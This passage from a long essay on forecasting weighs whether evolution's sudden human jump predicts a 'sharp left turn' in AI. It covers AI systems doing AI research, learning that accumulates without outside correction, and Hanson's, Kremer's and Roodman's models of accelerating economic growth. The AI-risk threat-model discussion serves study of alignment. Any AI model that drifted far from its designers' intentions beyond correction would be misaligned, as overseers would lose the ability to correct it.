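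Byrnes also raises an objection to his own view, and grants that it has some truth: philosophy and economics, where people must rely most on discernment, have not progressed quickly. This suggests that an AI with all three ingredients would advance unevenly, moving fastest where experiments or proofs could correct its judgment.

### Ev returns after 100,000 years

Byrnes replaces the comparison with evolution by inventing Ev, a minor goddess who designs and builds humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave descendants, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sugar. She tests a few groups in Africa, makes some adjustments, and leaves. She returns in 2025 and finds ice cream, birth control, video games and nuclear weapons.

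Ev stands for AI developers, a person's learning in one lifetime stands for AI training, and Ev's 100,000-year absence stands for a period in which trained AI systems work things out for themselves. During that time, nobody improved the humans' brains or gave them new lessons from outside. Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and has sometimes come back to find them behaving strangely, usually because the climate had changed or a new species had arrived. No other creature has changed its own circumstances as much as humans have.

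Pope's objection doesn't apply to this story, because Ev's humans can build a culture from the start, without a long period of wasted learning before the jump. Byrnes adds that the change wasn't a one-time release. He expects Ev would be even more surprised if she left for another 100,000 years.

But the story uses the same human history as before, so it doesn't give us a second case. It only changes what we compare that history with. The comparison also depends heavily on Ev's absence, whereas developers can inspect their systems every day. Byrnes calls this an important objection. He also guesses that the transition to AI with all three ingredients will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

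### AI systems that do AI research

Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that help improve AI will repeat the human mechanism. Pope answers that the resulting jump would be smaller and less abrupt, but this doesn't persuade Mowshowitz. Once an AI can do the work of a human researcher, developers can run many copies of it at machine speed. AI would presumably take over some research jobs before others, which would spread the change out. Mowshowitz thinks the change would still take a few years at most, whereas industrial civilization took centuries to get this far.

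Their disagreement about abruptness depends partly on the timescale we compare against. Human culture also grew in small steps each year, and it looks like a jump only when compared with genetic change. A transition lasting a few years could seem just as abrupt to a government that needs three years to pass a law.

Byrnes thinks AI research by AI is a route to faster progress that has no precedent in the human past. In a comment on his post, he compares it to early humans breeding more intelligent children, which they never did. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, so he thinks the real parallel to the human jump would be a single AI design that kept getting more capable without anyone redesigning it.

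### Choosing a level of description

Pope, Mowshowitz and Byrnes could agree on every fact about human history and AI development and still disagree about whether the mechanism is absent from AI, because each describes the mechanism at a different level of detail.

| Description of the mechanism | In the human jump? | In AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Death erased nearly all learning, until culture saved some of it | Yes, on Pope's account | No, because developers keep their models and data |
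| A learning process about a billion times larger than the one in use became available | Yes, on Pope's account | Nobody has identified a comparable reserve |
| Learners began to build on what earlier learners had found | Yes | Yes, with people choosing much of what to keep |
| Results began to accumulate without outside correction | Yes | Only in part so far, but this could change |

Either side can support its view by choosing how specifically to describe the mechanism. No AI will ever have a mechanism that includes campfires, but almost any learning system has it if the description is only that learning started to accumulate.

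We can rule out descriptions that include details that made no difference to the jump. The jump would probably have happened without campfires in particular, so they don't belong in the mechanism. But both serious candidates pass this test. If animals had never lost their learning, no reserve would have built up, and progress would have started earlier and been less sudden. If learning had never begun to accumulate, there would have been no jump.

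The reserve, though, matters most to how large and sudden a jump is, while accumulation without correction matters most to whether a learner can end up far from anything its designer foresaw. Soares predicted both outcomes when he predicted a sharp left turn. Pope's explanation is a good reason not to use the human jump to predict an equally huge and sudden rise in AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to ignore human history when asking what happens to a learner that nobody corrects.

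*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) suggests making the second question more precise by using the concept of "slack", which it defines as the room an inner learning process has before an outer process corrects it. Natural selection left an enormous amount of slack, since by Pope's figures a brain made over a billion updates for each correction. In AI, one might count the reasoning steps a model takes between rewards. A commenter pointed out that measuring slack wouldn't end the argument. Pope's side might concede if there were a lot, but Soares's side would still worry if there were little, because developers might not use their control well.

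### Absent when?

A forecast about 2030 can set aside the human jump only if the mechanism behind it is absent from AI in 2030, not just today. The baker in the second town could ignore the fire in the first because she had no rival whose shop could burn down, but that would change if a rival opened next spring.

The transport formula from the previous section allows for this, because it uses the chance that the new case *will* have the mechanism. With the rates from the bakery survey, a 40 percent chance that the mechanism will be present by the date in question raises the forecast from 0.05 to 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39.

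Pope's version of the mechanism will probably stay absent, since no developer has a reason to repeatedly throw away billions of steps of learning. The version in which results accumulate without correction is less certain to stay absent. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that AI systems, unlike people, couldn't develop new mathematics without a proof assistant to judge the results. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs written in ordinary language. An Olympiad problem is far smaller than a new branch of mathematics, and its setters already know the answer. But the models had to judge for themselves whether an argument was valid, which suggests that they had acquired more of the second ingredient, selection.

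Byrnes's other remark was about the third. People who realize that a belief is false can drop it for good. He argued that the AI models then publicly available could do this only within their context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, or when developers retrained them. Kulveit had made the same complaint about GPT-4 in 2023, saying that anything new you explained to it was lost when you opened a new chat.

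Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Success on long tasks doesn't establish that a model has it, because the model might work for many hours on one task and retain nothing for the next. A more direct test would have a model work on one subject for several months, without its developers retraining it, and then check whether it could solve problems it couldn't solve at the start.

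Results can also accumulate in a company, even if no single model remembers them. If AI agents run experiments and write code, the company's researchers can keep what works and use it to build the next model. They then provide the outside correction that Ev's humans lacked. As agents take on longer tasks, the researchers will have more work to check each time they look.

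## Would the argument rule out every reference class?

The details of a past event never recur exactly. If forecasters may discard a case whenever its explanation doesn't carry over to the present, then with enough research they could discard every case in any reference class. Mowshowitz objected that Pope's standard would throw out most or almost all arguments from reference classes, because we can usually find a mechanism in the past case that does not directly apply to AI. An argument is too broad if it discards Seymour Fox's figures for curriculum teams along with the human jump.

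Pope denied that his standard was unusual. He wrote that most pairs of facts are not evidence about each other, and that the dust specks on his pillow, for example, are no guide to North Korea's nuclear weapons program. Mowshowitz agreed about the dust but answered that evolution and AI development are not such an arbitrary pair. He added that even when we can learn about one thing from another, their causes usually differ in important ways. A difference in causes should therefore weaken the inference but not necessarily rule it out.

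A commenter who sided with Pope offered a case where explaining a past pattern does end its use as a guide. Natural selection mostly favors individuals over groups, for reasons biologists understand. Elections between parties have groups built into them, so nobody should cite evolution to argue that elections can't favor groups. Forecasters need a way to tell cases like this from cases like Fox's curriculum teams.

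### Ten late buildings

Suppose a town has put up ten public buildings, and all ten opened at least six months late. The town engineer knows the worst accident at each site. She is now planning an eleventh, a library.

| Building | What made it late | Why the library is safe from this |
|---|---|---|
| School | Diggers hit a medieval graveyard | Archaeologists have already cleared the site |
| Clinic | The steel supplier went bankrupt | The library has a timber frame |
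| Office block | A crane fell over | The library is too low to need one |
| Theater | The river flooded the basement | The library is on a hill |
| Fire station | A neighbor sued over lost daylight | The library has no neighbors |
| Swimming pool | The tiles came in the wrong size | The library has no tiles |
| Hotel | The fire code changed halfway through | The next revision is five years away |
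| Museum | The architect quit | The library's drawings are finished |
| Bus depot | Workers found asbestos in the old garage | Nobody has ever built on the library's plot |
| Apartments | The electricians went on strike | Their union has just signed a three-year deal |

All ten delays have been correctly explained, and none of the mechanisms that caused them is present in the library project. If the engineer applies the absent-mechanism argument to one building at a time, she can dismiss all ten delays and promise that the library will open on schedule.

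To see why she shouldn't, suppose 60 different accidents could seriously delay any building, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or about 91 percent. The engineer has ruled out ten of them, but the chance that at least one of the other 50 will happen is still 87 percent.

The graveyard was the immediate cause of the school's delay. The cause it shares with other late building projects is that buildings are complicated, so many things can go wrong, and planners leave no time for problems they can't specify in advance. Without the graveyard, the school would still have had a 91 percent chance of running late. It would probably have opened on time if the planners had allowed an extra year for unspecified trouble.

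Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, makes the same distinction for real projects, including 24 buildings that cost an average of 36 percent more than planned. He accepts that bad weather, difficult ground and design changes cause overruns, but calls the planners' habit of underestimating these problems the root cause. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) applies this to geology. The ground may have caused the overrun, but the planners had been optimistic about it without investigating enough. Other researchers, in *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), treat design changes and inadequate planning as explanations in their own right, alongside optimism and deliberate underestimation.

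Forecasters often don't need to settle that dispute. Kahneman blamed overruns mainly on optimism, while Flyvbjerg blamed planners who deliberately gave low figures to get projects approved. They eventually agreed that both happen. Either would make the library late, so the engineer needs to know which one caused the past overruns only if one of them might not apply to the library, for instance because it is already funded and nobody gains from a low estimate.

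The same reasoning helps with a project that has no close precedent. NASA's cost engineers first estimated the Apollo moon program at $10 billion. After the agency's leaders criticized them for assuming that everything would work, the engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion. The leaders then raised it to $20 billion, which Congress approved. NASA's leaders could make this allowance without knowing which parts would fail, and Flyvbjerg considers it the main reason Apollo came in on budget.

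### A test for explained cases

In the earlier example with two causes, either the general tendency or the local mechanism could produce a jump alone, so finding one left less for the other to explain. The building delays are different because complexity and optimistic planning cause them *through* accidents, so finding an accident doesn't count against those causes. Once the engineer knows about the accident, she learns nothing more about the shared cause from the delay, but the accident is still evidence about it.

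Suppose she starts 10 percent confident that the town's buildings are fragile and 90 percent confident that they are sturdy. If they are fragile, each has a 91 percent chance of a serious accident. If they are sturdy, each has a 30 percent chance. One late building raises her confidence that they are fragile to 25 percent, and ten raise the odds to more than 7,000 to 1 in favor of fragile. Learning what the worst accident was at each site doesn't change these figures, provided that accidents at sturdy buildings are as likely to hit a graveyard as accidents at fragile ones.

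This suggests testing any explained case by asking whether the feature that defines the class makes mechanisms of this kind likely to arise. If it does, the case still counts, even if the particular mechanism will never occur again. "This kind" has to include anything that would have produced the same outcome, because the forecaster wants to predict the outcome. The engineer should ask how often something stops work on a public building, not how often diggers find a graveyard.

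Some classes fail the test. Suppose all ten buildings were late because of a long strike at the region's only cement works, and the strike is now over. A single event would then have caused all ten delays, and nothing about public buildings made that event likely. The engineer would be right to give the delays little weight.

### Do optimizing processes leave reserves?

Soares's comparison puts natural selection and AI training in one class because both are optimizing processes, which search for designs that do better by some measure. Pope attributes the human jump to a huge reserve of learning that natural selection had left unused. Applying the test means asking whether optimizing processes in general tend to leave large reserves that something later releases.

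Soares's side has to say that they do, and needs a reason that doesn't depend on animals dying. One possibility is that a search finds improvements it can reach step by step, but misses those that require several changes at once. AI training could then have reserves too, even though developers keep their models. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that human writing is one. AI systems have already read much of the internet, but the commenter suspects that this text will suddenly become far more useful to them once their understanding passes some threshold. The commenter calls this a "massive culture overhang".

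Another commenter calculated how large such a reserve might be. Suppose an AI learned as efficiently as a person and read ten trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its training text. At one token per second, that is about 317,000 years of study. The commenter agrees that such an AI would cause an extremely abrupt jump if it arrived all at once, but doesn't expect it to, because current training is inefficient in many ways and there is no particular reason to think researchers will fix them all in one step. Many small improvements can use up a large reserve slowly.

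Other limits can slow the release of a reserve too. In a third commenter's example, a person takes a week to design an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75 percent chance. If each experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI achieves only about twice as many successes per day. So even if reserves are common, Soares's side still has to explain why they would be released suddenly.

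Pope has to say that the waste came from something peculiar to natural selection, namely that animals die and their genes don't record what their brains have learned. These facts would be true whether or not other optimizing processes leave reserves, so the reserve they created is weak evidence about those processes. AI developers, by contrast, look for wasted computing and save money when they find it.

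Pope reports that people who hear this argument in person often change the comparison, likening natural selection to AI programmers rather than to the training process. It is sensible to look for a shared cause there, since the engineer also had to look for the cause behind the accidents. Pope answers that programmers' reasons for choosing a training method are very different from the reasons evolution produced brains.

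Even someone who rejects Pope's answer can't establish much from one case. Suppose we are 10 percent confident that optimizing processes usually leave large reserves and release them suddenly. Using the same figures as for the buildings, natural selection had a 91 percent chance of doing so if that is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. The human jump then raises our confidence to 25 percent. Even that increase assumes that natural selection is a fair sample of optimizing processes, but people chose it because it had produced a jump.

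A better estimate would need more cases. Somebody could list other optimizing processes, such as markets, plant breeding and immune systems, decide in advance what counts as a large reserve, and count how many had one. Mowshowitz counts several human jumps instead of one, but they all happened to the same species, so they resemble repeated delays at one building site more than delays at ten different sites. Pope also has too few cases, since one reserve with an unusual origin can't show that reserves are rare.

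### Plato and the project manager

Pope's refusal to learn from the human jump can sound like the engineer's refusal to learn from ten late buildings. *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky's dialogue about sleep and death, addresses this resemblance. In the dialogue, Plato treats each difference Phaecrinon points out as more special pleading, like a software manager's claim that his project is different because he has better programmers.

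Phaecrinon separates a bad excuse from a good objection by asking whether the cases come from "a structurally similar causal generator", as textbook projects do. He says the record of past cases is the better guide when many people have tried the same task, can't calculate the details, and tend to be too optimistic. Calculation is better when engineers understand every part and routinely predict results in advance, as with a new bridge design. When people can't agree on what a new process resembles, there may be no good way to predict it.

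Plato's best reply is that Phaecrinon relies on hindsight. Phaecrinon thinks it is clear that someone who always finishes the Christmas shopping a day early shouldn't expect to finish a textbook a day early too. Plato answers that we know this only because textbooks have run late. The first textbook author in history might have expected to finish with even more time to spare, reasoning that writing is entirely under the author's control, while nobody can foresee traffic and crowded shops.

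Yudkowsky later gave a stricter criterion in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The past cases should resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another, and the forecaster should have selected them all in the same way. Students' homework meets this standard, since the same student tends to finish at about the same time before each deadline, but Yudkowsky thinks AI does not. One writer groups AI with prophecies of a new world and says none of them has come true. The economist Robin Hanson compares it with farming and industry, which each brought faster economic growth. Yudkowsky, if he had to choose, would compare it with the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterward that they chose the right class. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

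But "resemble" is hard to define. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson (2008) argues that which likenesses matter depends on the purpose. If a hammer and a mask have similar textures and colors, that likeness matters to someone decorating a wall but is superficial to someone who has to carry them. The test for explained cases partly answers Hanson's point, because the likenesses that matter for predicting delays or jumps are those that make the mechanisms behind them more or less likely.

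A forecaster can also check an excuse without knowing how the new case will turn out, by asking whether people in the earlier cases could have made the same excuse. Nine of the town's ten buildings had no graveyard beneath them, and their planners could truthfully have said so, but those buildings were late anyway. "We have better programmers" fails in the same way if earlier managers said it with as much reason and still finished late. Phaecrinon's objection passes this check because dead bodies decay, and nobody has ever woken from sleep in a decaying body.

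Pope argues that AI developers keep what their models learn, whereas natural selection could not keep what individuals learned. His point passes the check, but only because the class contains no case besides the human jump, and so no other case that might have refuted it. He has to defend it by showing how keeping or losing what is learned affects progress.

### Explanations found after the event

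People find it much easier to explain an event once they know that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. For some groups, the account ended with a sentence saying how the war had ended, and for most of these groups that sentence was false.

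Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. Fischhoff ran similar comparisons with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by 11 percentage points on average.

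The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. In a second experiment, people who were asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending still overestimated what they would have known. Something similar could happen to the town engineer. Once she knows that a graveyard delayed the school, the graveyard stands out, and she may forget how many other things could have gone wrong.

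FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

Evidence also conflicts on whether an explanation makes the effect stronger. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, describe an earlier study in which people explained data that seemed to show that taking risks makes someone a better firefighter, or a worse one. People kept believing what they had explained even after the researchers told them the data were fake. But in two experiments of their own, with 112 online workers and 166 students, Munnich and colleagues found little sign that outcomes or explanations biased people. They suspect this was because they had also asked everyone to explain the opposite result.

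If people can explain almost any jump, an explanation of this one should barely change a forecast. In the earlier two-cause example, the past jump raised the probability of a general tendency to 0.65 and that of the local mechanism to 0.50. Suppose historians would find a convincing local mechanism 95 percent of the time if it was present and 80 percent of the time if it was absent. If they report finding one, the probability that it was present rises only to 0.54, and the probability of a general tendency falls only to 0.62. If they would find one only 5 percent of the time when it was absent, the figures would be 0.95 and 0.34.

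An explanation deserves more trust if people can check parts of it without relying on the jump itself, as they can with Pope's estimate of how fast brains learn.

Fischhoff's experiment suggests a harder check, which is to ask people who don't know the outcome to predict it from the explanation. The town engineer could show an outsider the ground surveys and contracts for twenty buildings in other towns and see whether the outsider can pick out the ones that opened late. Nobody can do this for the human jump, because everyone who could read the explanation already knows what happened.

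## Can a pattern across past transitions hold when each had a different cause?

The town engineer could use ten late buildings as a guide because she knew roughly why public buildings run late. Robin Hanson, by contrast, forecasts economic growth from past transitions without having settled what caused any of them. Farming and factories have little in common, and whatever speeds up growth next will probably resemble neither, so his forecast is clearly open to the absent-mechanism argument.

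### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reconstructed world output over the last two million years. Before modern times most people lived close to subsistence, so he could estimate output from population. He described this history as a few "growth modes". Output doubled at regular intervals within each mode, and grew far faster in each mode than in the one before.

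| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The top row tracks the size of the largest brains, which Hanson uses as a stand-in for growth before there were people. When two modes overlap, he combines them with this equation:

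Output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes, and a measures how far one replaces the other. If a is 1, the two contributions add up. Hanson estimates that a is 2.4 for hunting and farming. If farming contributes three units and hunting one, the total is about 3.1 instead of 4, so the smaller mode adds little and the economy switches sharply. This makes sense for two ways of life that compete for the same land. He estimates that a is 0.094 for farming and industry, so each made the other more productive and the change was gradual.

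The model's average error is 1.7 percent. In the model, the industrial transition is unfinished, and the new mode overtakes the old only in 2020. Its doubling time for industry is therefore about six years, although output was doubling about every fifteen years.

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that every transition's speed-up comes from the same distribution. This treats the transitions as exchangeable, like the cases in Laplace's rule. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode.

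Hanson offers some guesses about causes. A new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy may get more chances to discover one. But in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he calls economists "still pretty ignorant about the causes of the previous transitions".

He has more to say about the next one. About 70 percent of the world's income pays for human labor, and people multiply slowly. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove that limit, since factories could build them as fast as the economy needed them. Space colonies or new energy sources would matter much less, because we spend so little of our income on land and energy. (Hal Finney, who passed the 2004 essay on to a mailing list, noticed that Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as useful as the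 computer. He asked how the two claims fit together.)

### How firm are the numbers?

Hanson wrote in 2004 that each mode had grown 150 to 300 times faster than its predecessor, and he expected output to double every seven to sixteen days after the next transition. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he put the speed-up at 60 to 250 times and the new doubling time at a week to a month.

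The two essays, written four years apart, drew on the same history but used different doubling times for industry. The earlier one used the model's six years, and the later one used the fifteen years that economists had observed, which makes industry's growth only 60 times faster than farming's. The top of the earlier range came from comparing the growth of brains with the expansion of the universe. The 2008 forecast of a week to a month doesn't quite follow from its own figures, since dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The forecast fits the six-year figure better.

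The choice of equation matters even more. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four modes, with an average error of 1.8 percent, almost as good as the first model. The extra mode has a doubling time of 58 years and seems to be there only to make the curve bend slowly enough. But it adds two much smaller speed-ups to the list, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from 0.05 years (18 days) to 4 years (growth of about 19 percent a year).

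The figures for hunting are especially weak, because Hanson had just two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. In the Metaculus essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, written for a contest on AI progress, the forecaster Ege Erdil says that the hunting phase may have begun only about 200,000 years ago. Its doubling time would then be around 10,000 years, and farming would have sped up growth by a factor of about 11, not 250. The speed-ups would then no longer show the consistency that Hanson had called remarkable.

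### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2008 debate with Hanson on these questions, Yudkowsky objected to extending a regularity past a change in its cause. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended a similar curve for computing power past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Human engineers had produced the trend so far, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why much faster minds would need the same eighteen months to design the next chip.

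*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an equally naive extrapolation, in which engineers who think at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9, then 4.5, and computers become infinitely fast after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this prediction either, and thinks it shows only that progress should be faster than the old curve, by an amount nobody can calculate.

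He connects this to the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This relationship, called the Phillips curve, suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the observations came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers came to expect higher prices and took them into account, and the curve shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists who want to predict the effects of a new policy should model things the policy won't change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them.

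Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then leveled off. Someone with only that record would have expected it to level off again. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the number of neutrons would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Fermi knew this would happen because he had calculated that each neutron would now lead to more than one new neutron.

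Fermi could use his theory to predict both that the pattern would break and when. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence this well. He can argue that Hanson's pattern might break, and that growth would probably be faster than Hanson expects if it did, but he has no calculation to replace it. He also objects that nobody should be able to predict the next doubling time as narrowly as Hanson does, but concedes that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious way to argue.

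### Hanson's replies

Hanson thinks it is far too easy to invent plausible causes. In a December 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he calls the distant future "just the wrong place to try new things". He says we should test new concepts and theories on familiar cases and apply only the successful ones to distant cases, where we know little.

About two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky (2008) had replied to Hanson's post about the hammer and the mask. His reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, argued that the choice of a concept already contains a theory. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know how it affects the connection between nerves and muscles. Either way, we have decided which facts about Socrates matter. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who applies the word "singularity" to brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already assumed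 most of their conclusion.

Hanson commented that his concepts came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them for decades, and were not an arbitrary list of past events. This supports his account of what cheap machine labor would do well, since economists have often studied what happens when an input to production becomes cheaper. It is much weaker support for the claim that each mode is a hundred or more times faster than the last, because there are no cases to test that claim on except the three speed-ups he used to make it.

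In reply to the December post, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that some imaginable observers would have had too little evidence to make a decent forecast. Hanson's rule protects forecasters from bad theories, but an observer who followed it might have failed to foresee human intelligence.

In a comment on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation, and said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Toward the outside end, forecasters use concepts close to the surface of things, such as doubling times, which have proved useful in many settings, while toward the inside end they use concepts about hidden workings and longer chains of inference. On this view Hanson and Yudkowsky are both theorizing, and each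 has to show that his concepts are reliable. Hanson still makes this demand in *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests testing an abstract claim on examples to which it should apply.

### A trend that outlived its mechanisms

The history of computing power per dollar shows that a trend can survive a change of mechanism. Moore's law applies only to chips, but Kurzweil's broader curve begins around 1900. Over that period, computers went from mechanical parts to electrical relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, while the computing power that a thousand dollars could buy kept rising.

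An engineer in 1950 might have known that computers had improved over the previous decade because vacuum tubes had become better and more reliable, and that tubes could not go on improving for much longer. If she had applied the absent-mechanism argument, she would have ignored that earlier progress when forecasting the age of the transistor. Her forecast would have been badly wrong, even though her beliefs about tubes were true.

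The successive devices shared a market that paid for cheaper computing and many engineers trying to supply it. When one device neared its limits, money and talent moved to the next. Yudkowsky suggests that the forecast may even have helped cause the trend, if the chipmaker Intel adjusted its research budget to keep up with the industry's expectations.

This is compatible with his objection. Replacing tubes with transistors changed what the engineers built, whereas replacing the engineers with much faster minds would change the source of the trend. But a trend can end even when its source stays the same. The rapid rise in the speed of individual processors ended in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. The same industry was working on both, and in 2003 the two trends looked equally dependable. Transistors were still getting smaller, but running them faster made chips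 too hot.

Hanson's pattern could hold even though hunters, farmers and factory owners did different things, if some underlying factor stayed the same. Some economists think they have identified that factor.

### One feedback for all of history

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth feeds on itself through population:

1. More people have more ideas.
2. Everyone can use a good idea at once, so output rises.
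3. When people live near subsistence, more output allows more children to survive.
4. The larger population has still more ideas.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size in a record going back a million years. The feedback would produce this pattern.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a related model to world output since 10,000 BC. Without the random shocks and other refinements he adds, it comes down to one line:

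Growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 683, 467 and 319 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3,200 years. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic.

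On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves along a straight line, and neither needs a special cause. His preferred estimate is that output becomes infinite around 2047, with a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it never does. That probability assumes the model is right, but the model must eventually fail because infinite output is physically impossible. Roodman treats the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroyed something the economy depends on.

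If Kremer is right, explaining the past transitions makes them more useful to a forecaster. Hanson has only three speed-ups as evidence, and loses a third of it if one turns out to have had a local cause. On Kremer's account, every century of growth is an observation of the same process, including the centuries without a revolution. A forecaster would then ask whether more output still leads to more ideas, and does so faster than ideas get harder to find, instead of whether AI resembles farming.

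The explanation also gives a reason for the pattern to stop. Open Philanthropy, where Roodman worked, describes how the third step has failed over the last century or so, as women in most of the world had fewer children while living standards rose. *Hyperbolic growth* includes the argument that growth has probably peaked, since the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in 1965 but only about 3.5 percent a year after it had doubled three times. The long-run curve alone gives no reason to expect this slowdown, but someone who knew the mechanism would expect growth to stop accelerating once extra wealth no longer led to more people.

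### Could AI restore the feedback?

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that a pattern across past transitions could hold even when each had a different cause. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a richer economy can build more AI systems, no matter how few children people have.

Charles Jones's 1995 theory that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates helps show how much this would change. Suppose the growth rate of knowledge equals the number of researchers divided by the square root of existing knowledge. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves every time knowledge quadruples. But if the number of researchers rises in proportion to knowledge, because better technology pays for more of them, the growth rate doubles instead, even though ideas get harder to find at the same pace in both cases. Roodman similarly considers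 studies showing diminishing returns to research compatible with accelerating growth.

The argument depends on AI replacing researchers almost completely. Hanson points out that most tasks in an economy complement one another, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work in a laboratory and people had to do the rest, the laboratory could work only as fast as those people, and the number of people would again limit growth.

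Davidson's forecast could still hold even if Hanson's pattern does not. It assumes that the feedback was real and that AI will restore the broken step, and neither assumption requires the next transition to be about as large as the last two.

### Was it really one process?

Kremer had a check that didn't rely on the world curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people means more ideas, the largest of these populations should have ended up with the most advanced technology and the smallest with the least. Europeans found that order when they arrived, and the people of Flinders Island had already died out. But there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate and in the animals and plants available to domesticate.

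In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, who studies the effects of AI, argues that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. He also distrusts the estimates of ancient populations. These are a serious problem because there are no population counts from 5000 BC, and a model fitted to guesses may just reproduce the assumptions behind them. Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may instead have been a separate change from one kind of growth to another. He concludes that we have less reason to expect another growth explosion than the hyperbolic curve suggests.

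In a comment on the essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had set too precise a standard. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate had been roughly proportional to output, which would make B equal to 1. Roodman thinks it matters more whether B is greater than zero, because any positive value makes growth accelerate. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth* and judged that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously.

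Two papers from 2025 find a break in the population record. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits one accelerating curve from 10,000 BC to about 1700 and a second, much steeper one after that. The curves cross in 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. If the first curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which uses 206 population estimates, dates the change to 1680–1690. A single feedback of constant strength would not produce a sudden break, so these results favor the accounts of Garfinkel and Hanson over Kremer's.

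Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels, because population and carbon dioxide in the air rose together from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence, since almost everything in the modern economy rose together then. China's population also roughly doubled in the eighteenth century, without an industrial revolution. Curves like these can mislead about the future too. Yakovenko's curve predicts that world population will peak in 2030, while the United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s.

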